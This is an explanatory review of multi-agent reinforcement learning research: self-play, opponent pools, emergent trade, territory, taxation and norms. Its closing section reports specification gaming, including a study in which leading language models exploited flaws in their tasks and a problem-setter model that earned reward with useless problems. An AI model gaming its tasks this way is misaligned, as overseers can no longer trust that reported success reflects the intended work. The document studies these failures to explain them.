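The remainder is a weak rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each agent has an edge of 0.2 over the next. A league table would rank A first and would not show the cycle.

Self-play suits games that are mostly transitive. It keeps an agent matched with an opponent of about equal strength, where a small improvement changes the win rate most. In the Elo system used in chess, the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as the rating difference d changes. With the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)), a small improvement raises the win rate about 38 times as much at d = 0 as at d = 5, so an agent that already wins nearly every game against an opponent learns almost nothing from playing it again. If the advantage were instead exactly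 the difference in ratings, any fixed opponent would do, because an improvement would show up equally against everyone.

In a mostly cyclic game, an agent that beats the latest version may still lose to earlier ones. Real games tend to combine cycles with differences in overall strength. *A-PSRO* (2023) describes earlier work that compares their structure to a spinning top, with one dimension for strength and another for cycles.

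### Keeping the old opponents

The usual remedy is to keep earlier policies and train against a varied selection of them. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent meets past versions that play rock half the time and past versions that play paper the other half, its best move is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors becomes the best move only once paper is common enough in the pool. The latest agent still switches moves, but less and less often, and the pool as a whole approaches the equilibrium of one third each, although no single agent does.

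Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measure the performance of whole populations. In one of their methods, each new agent trains against the equilibrium mixture of the existing ones, as in Policy-Space Response Oracles. In another, each useful agent trains only against opponents it already beats or draws with. Training against scissors, for example, makes an agent that plays rock more reliable at it. If it trained against paper instead, it would drift towards scissors. If the rock, paper and scissors agents all worked on their weaknesses in this way, they would become more alike and the population would lose its variety.

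They tested these methods on two games with strong cycles. In the first, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas. The higher bid takes each area, and whoever takes more areas wins. A split of 5-0-5 beats 4-4-2, which beats 1-3-6, which beats 5-0-5. In the second game, which has a similar structure, players place servers to attract customers. In both games, the method of practising one's strengths did best and ordinary self-play did worst.

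A good part of this gap, however, arose because self-play keeps only its final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents self-play had produced, it still did worst in the second game, but by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the population methods.

A pool can still mislead if it lacks a strategy. In a pool of only rock and paper, for example, rock looks useless because scissors, the one strategy it beats, is missing. Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem also does not cover social dilemmas, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

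Someone modelling a society may not need to remedy cycling, since some animal populations oscillate in this way, and fashions and tactics come back. Adding a pool of past opponents then means making an assumption about the society, roughly that people still have to deal with strategies from long ago. Leibo and colleagues speculate that something like this is true of humans, whose long cultural memory may be what allows innovations to build on one another.

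### Simulated sumo

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) tested how far back the pool of opponents should go, using a sumo match between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants". An agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner gets 1,000 and the loser −1,000. In a draw both get −1,000, so stalling is no better than losing.

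Agents rewarded only for winning would not get far, because a humanoid that moves at random cannot stand. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a designed curriculum, adding a reward for standing up and staying near the centre. They faded this reward out over the first 10–15% of training and left the rest to competition. Agents that kept the extra reward throughout learned to stand and move towards the centre, but they lost clearly to agents whose extra reward had faded out, which developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, one agent learned to charge, and the other learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

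Bansal and colleagues then trained agents against four ranges of past opponents and had these agents fight each other. The table gives their average results. The remaining matches were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
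| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent produced the fewest wins for both ants and humanoids. But humanoids trained against versions from the whole history lost slightly more often than those trained against the latest. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and gives its opponent nothing to learn from.

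Some of what the wrestlers learned carried over to a task without an opponent. In a simulated wind, a humanoid trained in sumo stayed up for 372 steps on average, against 179 for one that had learned only to walk. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. The gain was clearer than that of the hide-and-seek agents, probably because staying upright is the same skill in sumo and in wind.

### Capture the Flag

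Another way to get varied opponents is to train many agents at once. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on their screen and their game points, and each game used a newly generated map. Training matches paired agents of similar skill.

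Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because that reward came too rarely and too late. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore let the population work out its own rewards for events in the game. They chose 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, but did not set how much each one counted. Each agent had its own weights for these events and learned from the weighted rewards. From time to time, the program replaced weak agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones, including their event weights.

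After about 450,000 games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players, on maps that neither had seen. After practising for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents, two professional game testers were winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%. Part of the agents' advantage came from better aim and faster reactions. They hit their target 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. They still won more often than people when their aim was reduced to the human level.

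Early in training, the agents learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but later they mostly stopped. Towards the end, they spent more effort defending their own base. These shifts look like an autocurriculum in which old solutions lose their value as opponents change, but the agents' internal penalty for letting the enemy capture a flag also roughly doubled over the same period, which would encourage defence by itself. Leibo and colleagues mention a cleaner example from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that rediscovered some standard human opening sequences during self-play and later dropped them in favour of new ones.

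### Language models that play themselves

Since 2025, several groups have used self-play to train language models. They usually hope that competition will supply endless problems for practising general reasoning, rather than produce a better player.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, a version of poker with only three cards, and a negotiation over resources. At each turn the model wrote some reasoning and then a move. The only reward came at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

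The raw results are a noisy training signal because one network plays both roles, which have opposite goals, and many games favour one side. Liu and colleagues keep a running average result for each role in each game and subtract it from each new result. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a first player that wins 70% of games and loses the rest has an average of 0.4. A win for the first player then counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, while a win for the second player counts as 1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

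The researchers trained the models for 400 rounds and tested them on eight sets of questions, most of them in mathematics and none of them games. For comparison, they also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
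| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Remarkably, training on noughts and crosses and toy poker improved the models' mathematics, and poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4. Liu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning and found some of the same patterns in games and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one. But the gains were large only in the first three models, which had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions or reason. The last two gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have drawn out abilities that other kinds of training also draw out.

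Liu and colleagues also compared opponents that learn with opponents that don't, which the hide-and-seek study did not do. Against random opponents, training collapsed. Against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved only for a while and then levelled off. In self-play, its reasoning continued to improve, and it won 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 rounds earlier. The reasoning scores are the evidence for progress. The steady win rate, which the researchers take as confirmation that the challenge kept pace, shows that the opponents were well matched, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about 50% of its games, and one cycling through the same strategies might too.

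Three games is a small set, and people had to write them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had language models write new ones. Fixed code handled the rewards and hidden information, so the model could not corrupt them. To check that a game matched its description, a second model wrote its own version from the same description, and both versions had to give the same results. This process produced 26 new games.

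Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play with their new method of adjusting rewards then raised it to 64.9. With Liu and colleagues' method, self-play reached only 62.7 and was unstable, because with hundreds of variants the model plays each one too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable. In three other models, self-play with the new method added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger player, but more variety in the games also helped. Going from 4 families of games to 23, with the same number of example games, raised the score from 59.1 to 63.5. Li and colleagues had to add that variety from outside, much as random walls did in hide-and-seek, because competition between equals did not supply it.

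In another form of self-play, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the characteristic failure of this autocurriculum to the problem-setter, which over long runs learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies the same arrangement on two tasks, one of which is predicting what a short program will print. Removing the filter that decides which problems enter training led to irreversible collapse under every reward scheme tested. Giving the problem-setter access to the true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's reward did not depend on them.

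Bailey and colleagues solved this by giving the model a third role, as a guide that scores each problem the model creates on how natural it is and how relevant it is to a list of unsolved target problems. The researchers supplied this list, which kept the model's problems useful. They applied the method to proving theorems in the computer language Lean. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion that had four attempts at each.

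## Territory, trade and rules in worlds of mixed interests

In hide-and-seek and sumo, one side's gain is the other's loss, but people who share a fishing ground or trade in a market also have some interests in common. Fishers compete for the same fish but all lose if the fish run out, and traders who haggle over a price can still both gain from the exchange. Researchers have put learning agents in similar situations and seen territories, barter, tax avoidance and the enforcement of taboos, though they built much more of the outcome into some of these worlds than into others.

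### Holding a patch of an orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, modelled a shared resource that its users can destroy. Agents walk about an orchard and earn reward only by collecting apples. How fast an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
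|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never grows back |

When an agent takes the last apple in a patch, no more grow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the shooter uses up time chasing and aiming.

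An agent alone in a small orchard learned to leave enough apples to regrow. Groups went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, which earned them no reward. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

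This recovery came from agents temporarily removing each other with the beam, rather than from restraint. When apples were scarce, agents learned that they could get more by removing a rival who would otherwise take them, and they later did this even when apples were more plentiful. Each hit reduced the number of harvesters for a while. For example, if every member of a group of twelve is out for 25 of every 100 steps, only nine are harvesting at any one time on average. With the beam disabled, agents frequently used up the apples before the end of the episode.

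Fighting therefore protected the orchard even though no agent was trying to guard a territory. To see whether territories could form, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. This agent kept the others out of part of the map, left enough apples there to regrow and collected more than they did. The other eleven overharvested the rest of the orchard. Economists would expect a private owner to conserve apples in this way, since an owner who can keep others out benefits from the apples it leaves. But this agent could keep the others out only because the designers had not given them the beam.

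The evidence on inequality comes from a separate experiment in which every agent had the beam. Equality here is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which gives 0.75 for two players who collect 30 and 10 apples. Equality was lower on maps whose walled regions had a single entrance than on maps with several entrances or no inner walls. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was richer.

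Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram for agents with and without the beam. Late in training, a shooter earned more than a peaceful agent whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. But the group earned the most in total when seven members were peaceful. Trial and error had ended the worst of the overharvesting, but the agents fought more than was best for the group.

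In a laboratory game that Perolat and colleagues cite, people often divided a similar resource into territories, as happens in some real fisheries. Players in Clean Up mostly took turns instead, perhaps because they can fine trespassers but not remove them. One armed agent can also hold part of an orchard alone, while dividing the river takes all five players.

Walls do not guarantee careful harvesting either. In the SocialJax version of the orchard, walls made almost no difference to wholly selfish agents. The language models in OpenSocialJax ate the last apple every time, but they had only five attempts at each map. Perolat and colleagues' agents overharvested for roughly 600 episodes before the harvest began to recover.

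### Farmers, prices and merchants

Trade is another way to gain from other people's resources. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could learn it from scratch. Ten players walk among apple and banana trees in a world called Fruit Market. Five are apple farmers, who pick ripe apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking ripe bananas. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other five are banana farmers, for whom the two fruits are swapped. A player loses 0.25 for each square it moves and 1 for each step in water. After 30 steps without eating, it also loses 1 per step until it eats.

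Players earn no reward for trading itself. A player can announce one of 18 offers, such as two apples for three bananas, with at most three of each fruit. If another player within four squares has announced a compatible offer, the simulator swaps the fruit.

The rewards make trade worthwhile but do not set the price. An apple farmer who gives three apples for one banana gives up a reward of 3 to get 8. One who gets three bananas for one apple gives up 1 to get 24. Banana farmers also gain at both prices.

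Each of 16 agents trained for about 800 million steps. At first they ate some of the fruit they were good at picking, but they soon specialised in picking it and traded it for the other kind. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, they tried several offers before settling on three apples for three bananas. With twice as many apple trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas. An even swap would still have benefited both sides, so the designers had not forced the price of apples down.

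When Johanson and colleagues made either kind of tree scarcer or more common, prices mostly moved as supply and demand would predict. They also made apples up to five times as rewarding for banana farmers to eat, expecting these farmers to outbid each other, but neither the price of apples nor the number picked went up.

The most sophisticated behaviour appeared on a map with three regions. Apples were plentiful on the left, bananas were plentiful on the right, and the middle had equal numbers of both. Players could not walk through the thin walls between regions but could trade across them. After the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle to a quarter, players mostly traded three apples for one banana at the left border, while at the right border they traded two apples for three bananas.

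An apple farmer in the middle could start with two apples, trade them on the right for three bananas, and then trade one banana on the left for three apples. It would end up with three apples and two bananas. To do this, it would have to resist eating a banana worth 8 and carry it across the region instead.

Two of the four apple farmers in the middle learned this early, and a third learned it late in training. Two of the four banana farmers learned the equivalent. Johanson and colleagues found that the four early merchants earned more than the other four agents in the middle, by 22% among apple farmers and 32% among banana farmers. The comparison covers eight agents from one population, and the merchants may have been better learners in other ways. But they picked less fruit than the others and bought about half of what they sold, so reselling was a substantial part of how they earned their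 reward.

No merchants appeared when the middle region had at least half its normal number of trees. None appeared on a map without walls either, even when prices at the two ends differed sharply.

### What Fruit Market needed for trade to appear

Johanson and colleagues are unusually open about how many of their choices mattered. They changed several of them one at a time and trained new populations:

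| Change | Effect on trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost none |
| No penalty for hunger, and farmers can pick only their own fruit | Trade appears, but later |
| Moving one square costs 1 instead of 0.25 | Largely disappears |
| Offers must match exactly | Little or none in 4 of 14 settings |
| Players drop or hand over fruit instead of making offers | None |
| An older learning algorithm | None |

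Trained agents almost never incur the hunger penalty, but early in training it gives them a reason to keep some spare fruit. Without it, they eat everything immediately and have nothing left to trade when they happen to try making an offer. Apple farmers also spend much of their time slowly picking bananas for themselves, so they have few apples to sell.

The older algorithm was advantage actor-critic, which Hughes and colleagues later used in Clean Up. Half of the 16 agents trained with it never scored above −970, the score a player gets for standing still and going hungry.

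A more basic objection, based on the fifth row of the table, is that the simulator protected property perfectly, without any effort from the players. No player could take fruit from another's store. Offers worked because the simulator exchanged both fruits at the same moment, so nobody could take one without giving the other. A player who dropped an apple in the hope of getting a banana had no such protection, since anyone could pick up the apple. The agents tried dropping and giving a few times and then stopped. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that real societies need conventions and institutions to protect property, and that their automatic swap does not explain how these could arise.

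### Trade without protection

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) removed this protection. In its Trading Game, four agents gather fruit and greens from opposite sides of a map. An agent eats 0.1 units of whatever it carries at every step. It gets a reward of 1 if it has both foods and 0.1 if it has only one. It also earns a reward for gathering newly grown food, but not for picking up food that an agent has dropped. Agents have nine actions, which are moving in four directions, standing still, and picking up or dropping each food. The game has no offers or automatic swaps.

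Days and nights each last 24 steps. At night, an agent can lose up to 10 reward per step unless it stays near a campfire in the centre. A day is long enough to empty one patch of food but not two, so agents tend to arrive at the fire with plenty of one food and none of the other. They then have the 24 steps of night to spend there.

For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents did nothing with this time. Then they began to exchange food. In four of the five runs, they formed pairs that traded in the same way each time. The two partners stood with a gap between them, each dropped half a unit, and then they changed places and picked up what the other had left. Each exchange gave an agent five steps with both foods, which was worth about 4.5 more than keeping its half unit.

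This routine would be needlessly complicated if nobody cheated, since the partners could meet on one square. Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance gives an agent time to take its food back. To test this, they took control of one partner at a time and tried to grab food without giving any, or to take back their own offer at the last moment. Every partner in all four runs withdrew its food in time. The researchers had more success when they controlled outsiders, stealing something from seven of the eight pairs.

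In the fifth run, two agents shared a patch of fruit while a third had a whole patch of greens. The third agent traded with one of the fruit agents and dropped some greens away from that partner. The other fruit agent went to collect them, which left the two partners free to trade. When the researchers prevented the third agent from dropping these extra greens, the other fruit agent got in the way of the trade and took food that the partners had put down for each other.

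Garbus and Pollack compare this with "tolerated theft", an idea from anthropology in which someone lets another take food because defending it would leave them worse off. One could also call it a bribe. Their intervention is good evidence that the offering prevented the interference. The offering appeared in four of 15 runs, including ten in which they changed how much of each food was available.

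Dropping food worked here but not in Fruit Market partly because of the night penalty. When Garbus and Pollack lowered it from 10 to 3, agents stayed out to gather both foods and traded less. When they removed it, agents sometimes dropped food they did not need, but few got anything in return. The campfire also brought the same partners together repeatedly, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Garbus and Pollack compare the exchanges to Tit for Tat. The fixed rate of eating probably helped too, because an agent could not eat its stock all at once and so always had food to experiment with.

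Removing the protection of property also changed the prices. When one food was 1.5 times as plentiful as the other, the agents in the Trading Game still exchanged them at close to one for one, although they could have dropped more of the plentiful food. In Fruit Market, the price followed the supply. Garbus and Pollack do not explain the difference, but it may arise because checking that a partner has dropped something is easier than insisting on a particular amount.

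### Taxing workers who adapt

In the worlds described so far, the rules stay fixed while the agents learn. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), another learner, the planner, changes some of the rules. Workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them in a market and build houses for coins. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulator divides the revenue equally among the workers.

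A worker's reward at each step is the change in its utility, u:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins a worker has, L is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. With η = 0.5, for example, 21 more coins raise utility by 2 for a worker who has 100, but by only about 1 for a worker who has 400. Workers get no reward for paying tax, avoiding it or choosing a trade.

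The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which the researchers defined in two ways. One is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The other is productivity multiplied by equality, so halving output while doubling equality leaves the score unchanged. The researchers choose how much equality counts, and the planner learns how to increase welfare by that measure.

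Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because each new tax schedule changes what the workers should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced a penalty for labour and then taxes, and exposed the workers to largely random tax rates before the planner started optimising them. Otherwise, inexperienced workers might have lost so much by working that they stopped.

As a check, the researchers first used an economy with a single decision, in which each worker's best choice does not depend on the others. The planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which gives the optimal tax for such an economy. In the full world with four workers, the learned taxes did better than the Saez formula by 8% on the average of utilities and by 12% on productivity times equality. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study,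 reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than with no taxes, which raises the product of the two by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

Zheng and colleagues say the planner outperformed the formula because the formula ignores interactions between workers. This is plausible, but the comparison also favours the planner because it learned from experience in the same world in which it was tested. The researchers did tune the formula, searching for the value of its main parameter that gave the best result.

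Zheng and colleagues report that workers also learned to game the tax schedule, lowering their tax bills, but that the learned taxes still improved welfare. Zheng, Trott and colleagues repeat this finding in their 2022 version, also called *The AI Economist*.

A made-up schedule shows how annual tax brackets can reward such behaviour. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins each year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. One who saves up wood and stone in the first year and earns all 200 coins in the second pays only 50. If the rates were swapped, the same delay would raise the tax from 20 to 50. Agents can learn to avoid tax this way without being programmed to, but the opportunity depends on the designers' decision to tax each year separately. The planner can respond by changing the rates, which makes the contest a small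 autocurriculum.

The market in this world makes trading even easier than Fruit Market does. Workers can place orders from anywhere on the map, and the simulator matches them automatically. As Johanson and colleagues point out, this rules out regional prices and the work of transporting goods. The workers also share one network, so none of them can learn to trade before the others. This design suits a study of taxes, but it means the market was built into the simulator.

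*TaxAgent* (2025) replaces the planner with a language model. The language model's tax system had the best social outcome of the four tested and again beat the Saez formula, with more equality and no substantial loss of productivity. The test still used a simulated economy, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their own conclusions to any real economy.

### Practising on a harmless berry

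Societies also manage shared resources without a central planner. *Deep mechanism design* notes that communities often develop their own norms for grazing, fishing and irrigation. A norm works only if people follow it and, usually, if some people punish those who don't. Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to follow and enforce norms in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and another paper in 2022.

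The agents earn reward by eating berries. One kind is poisonous, but its harm is delayed. The delay makes it hard for an agent to learn that the berry is poisonous, because by the time the harm comes, the agent has done many other things that could have caused it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *credit assignment* problem.

The designers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that eats one becomes visibly marked, and others can earn a reward by punishing it. The punishment comes much sooner than the illness, so agents can more easily connect it with the berry. Agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it.

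In a third version, the designers also forbade a harmless berry. With this extra rule, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and the group did better in the middle stages of training, even though agents lost reward by avoiding the berry and could be punished for eating it.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* attributes this to practice. An agent has no reason to respect a taboo until others punish offenders, and it cannot learn to punish unless there are offenders to practise on. If agents at first eat all kinds of berry equally often, a second taboo doubles the number of offenders. Agents find and hit a marked offender in the same way whichever berry it ate, so practice in enforcing the pointless rule helps them enforce the useful one. This explanation also fits the timing of the benefit, because practice matters less once agents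 have mastered the skill, but the pointless rule still keeps them from eating good food.

The learning effect is real and hard to predict from the rules, but the designers supplied the norm itself. They chose the forbidden berries, made offenders visible and rewarded agents for punishing them, whereas in Clean Up punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. The experiment is therefore much more informative about how an existing norm spreads through a population than about where norms come from. The agent that blocked exchanges in the Trading Game is a better example of an unplanned sanction, since nobody had rewarded it for interfering.

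### How much the rules had already settled

The designers of all five worlds supplied what Hertz and colleagues call the building blocks of strategies, such as moving and harvesting. They differed in what else they supplied:

| Outcome | Supplied by the designers | Left to learning |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A beam that only one agent has, and patches that regrow | Keeping others out, staying in one area and sparing apples |
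| Barter in Fruit Market | Specialised farmers, hunger, secure property and automatic swaps | When to trade, at what price and whether to become a merchant |
| Exchange in the Trading Game | Dangerous nights, one campfire and foods that grow far apart | The exchange itself, guarding against cheats and buying off a rival |
| Taxation | Skills, a market, annual brackets and the planner's goal | How much to work, how to pay less tax and which rates to set |
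| Taboos | The forbidden berries, a visible mark and a reward for punishing | Catching offenders and avoiding forbidden berries |

Dividing an outcome between the two columns in percentages makes no sense. Trade in Fruit Market disappears if the hunger penalty is removed or the learning algorithm is weaker, so the whole result depends on both.

It is more useful to ask what else the agents could have settled on under the same rules. In the berry world, they had little choice because the designers had decided which behaviour to punish, and the open question was how quickly and reliably agents would learn it. In Fruit Market, the rules defined what an exchange was, but agents could have used any of a range of prices, and three of the eight agents in the middle region never became merchants in the main experiment. In the Trading Game, the rules did not define an exchange, and no exchanges took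 place for most of the early training.

Fruit Market is a reasonable place to study how scarcity affects prices, because property is secure there, as it is in many real markets. But it cannot explain how property became secure. The Trading Game is more informative about that, but it shows only that a few agents can protect an exchange from a cheating partner when they have strong reasons to trade and meet the same partners every night. They were much worse at protecting it from outsiders.

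## When an unplanned strategy is a discovery and when it is a fault

Even when designers leave an outcome open, the strategy that agents settle on may reveal nothing about trade, territory or tools, because it may depend on a mistake in the simulator. Researchers often report that they did not anticipate a strategy, but this can mean four different things:

- The strategy is *unprogrammed* if nobody wrote it into the agents or the reward rule.
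- It is *unpredicted* if the research team did not expect it.
- It is *new* if nobody anywhere knew of it before.
- It is *unintended* if it relies on something the designers did not mean to be possible.

Nobody programmed the hiders in hide-and-seek to build forts, since they earned reward only for staying out of sight, but OpenAI's researchers had predicted that they would. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the first four stages surprised them.

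Most of what a learning agent does is unprogrammed in this sense. A program can surprise the people who wrote it because, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. The paper collects 32 stories from researchers who breed robots, creatures or programs in a computer by copying the best ones with small random changes. This method differs from reinforcement learning, but in both the researcher supplies a score and the computer searches for ways to raise it.

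A strategy can be unexpected without being new. In the hide-and-seek variant with food pellets, the hiders walled the seekers into a corner. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising", but people have imprisoned opponents for thousands of years. Lehman and colleagues stress that an experimenter's surprise is subjective, so another team might have expected the same result.

The standard example of a new strategy comes from Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. DeepMind, which built it, puts the chance of a player using AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Players around the world have since used AlphaGo to look for new moves, as Lee wrote in *8 years later* (2024). Move 37 was a new way to pursue the intended goal of winning. A program can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, so a move that wins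 in simulation also wins in a real game.

Unintended strategies can be already known or new. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert, and it exploited two bugs. In the first, which people already knew about, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and scored points for the kill. The game did not count this as a lost life, so the player could repeat it indefinitely. In the second, the player finished the first level in a particular way, after which the platforms blinked and the points kept coming. This raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about this bug.

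| Strategy | Unprogrammed | Unpredicted | New | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building forts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trapping the seekers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q\*bert: jumping off with an enemy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q\*bert: blinking platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hughes and colleagues write that agents may discover strategies unknown to the designer. Any strategy the designer didn't predict supports that claim, including both move 37 and the blinking platforms, so a modeller needs some other way to tell discoveries from faults.

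### Faults in the reward and faults in the physics

Engineers call one kind of fault *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues place this on the same spectrum as move 37 and say no objective way exists to distinguish the two. Both are unexpected ways of earning the reward, but only move 37 is what the designers wanted.

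Gaming the rules can be useful to a modeller of societies, though not to an engineer who wants a stack of blocks. Workers in *The AI Economist* learned to lower their tax bills by gaming the planner's rules, which was a useful result because real people have the same opportunity under a tax system. A strategy is a fault in a model if it depends on a feature of the simulator that represents nothing in the system under study. Krakovna and colleagues think the problem underlying simulator bugs is a failure of abstraction, in which the designer makes a false assumption about the world, often without noticing.

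The false assumption can be in the reward. Peter Krcah bred creatures made of blocks to jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some creatures' scores improved nearly tenfold, which looked like excellent jumping. Only by watching them did Krcah find that they were tall poles that kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

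The fault can also be in the simulator's physics. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for swimming, but the simulator calculated their motion by Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. The errors are small for slow motion but accumulate for fast motion. Some creatures learned to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

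A weight bouncing on a spring without friction is a simpler case of the same error. Its energy should stay constant, but at each step Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (ωh)²

where ω is how fast the weight oscillates and h is the length of a step. With ω = 1 and h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps. A weight that oscillates ten times more slowly gains only about 1% in the same 100 steps. Rapid twitching was therefore a good way to collect the error. After Sims corrected the simulator, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

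Engineers also face this problem with AI systems in use, where rewarding outcomes can produce unwanted strategies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of leading language models in eight environments. All the models exploited flaws in their tasks. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate of exploitation. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or allowing it to give up on a task it could not do, made exploitation much rarer but did not eliminate it.

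### Box surfing

Box surfing is harder to classify. A person who walks pushes backwards on the ground, and the ground pushes the person forwards. Someone standing on a box can push only against the box, so whatever drives the person forwards drives the box backwards, and at best the pair can jerk along a little. In the hide-and-seek simulator, the movement action applies a force F directly to the agent, and no other object receives the opposite push. When a seeker grabs the box under its feet, the two move as one body:

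acceleration = (F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

It is as if a sailor could drive a boat forwards by leaning on the mast.

Baker and colleagues present surfing as the fifth of the six stages that make up their main result, and in their closing discussion they also use it as their first example of how agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment".

Surfing is good evidence that learning agents keep creating new problems for each other, because such an autocurriculum doesn't require correct physics. It gave the seekers an advantage under rules that applied to both teams, and the hiders had to counter it. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to lock all the boxes after 458 million games.

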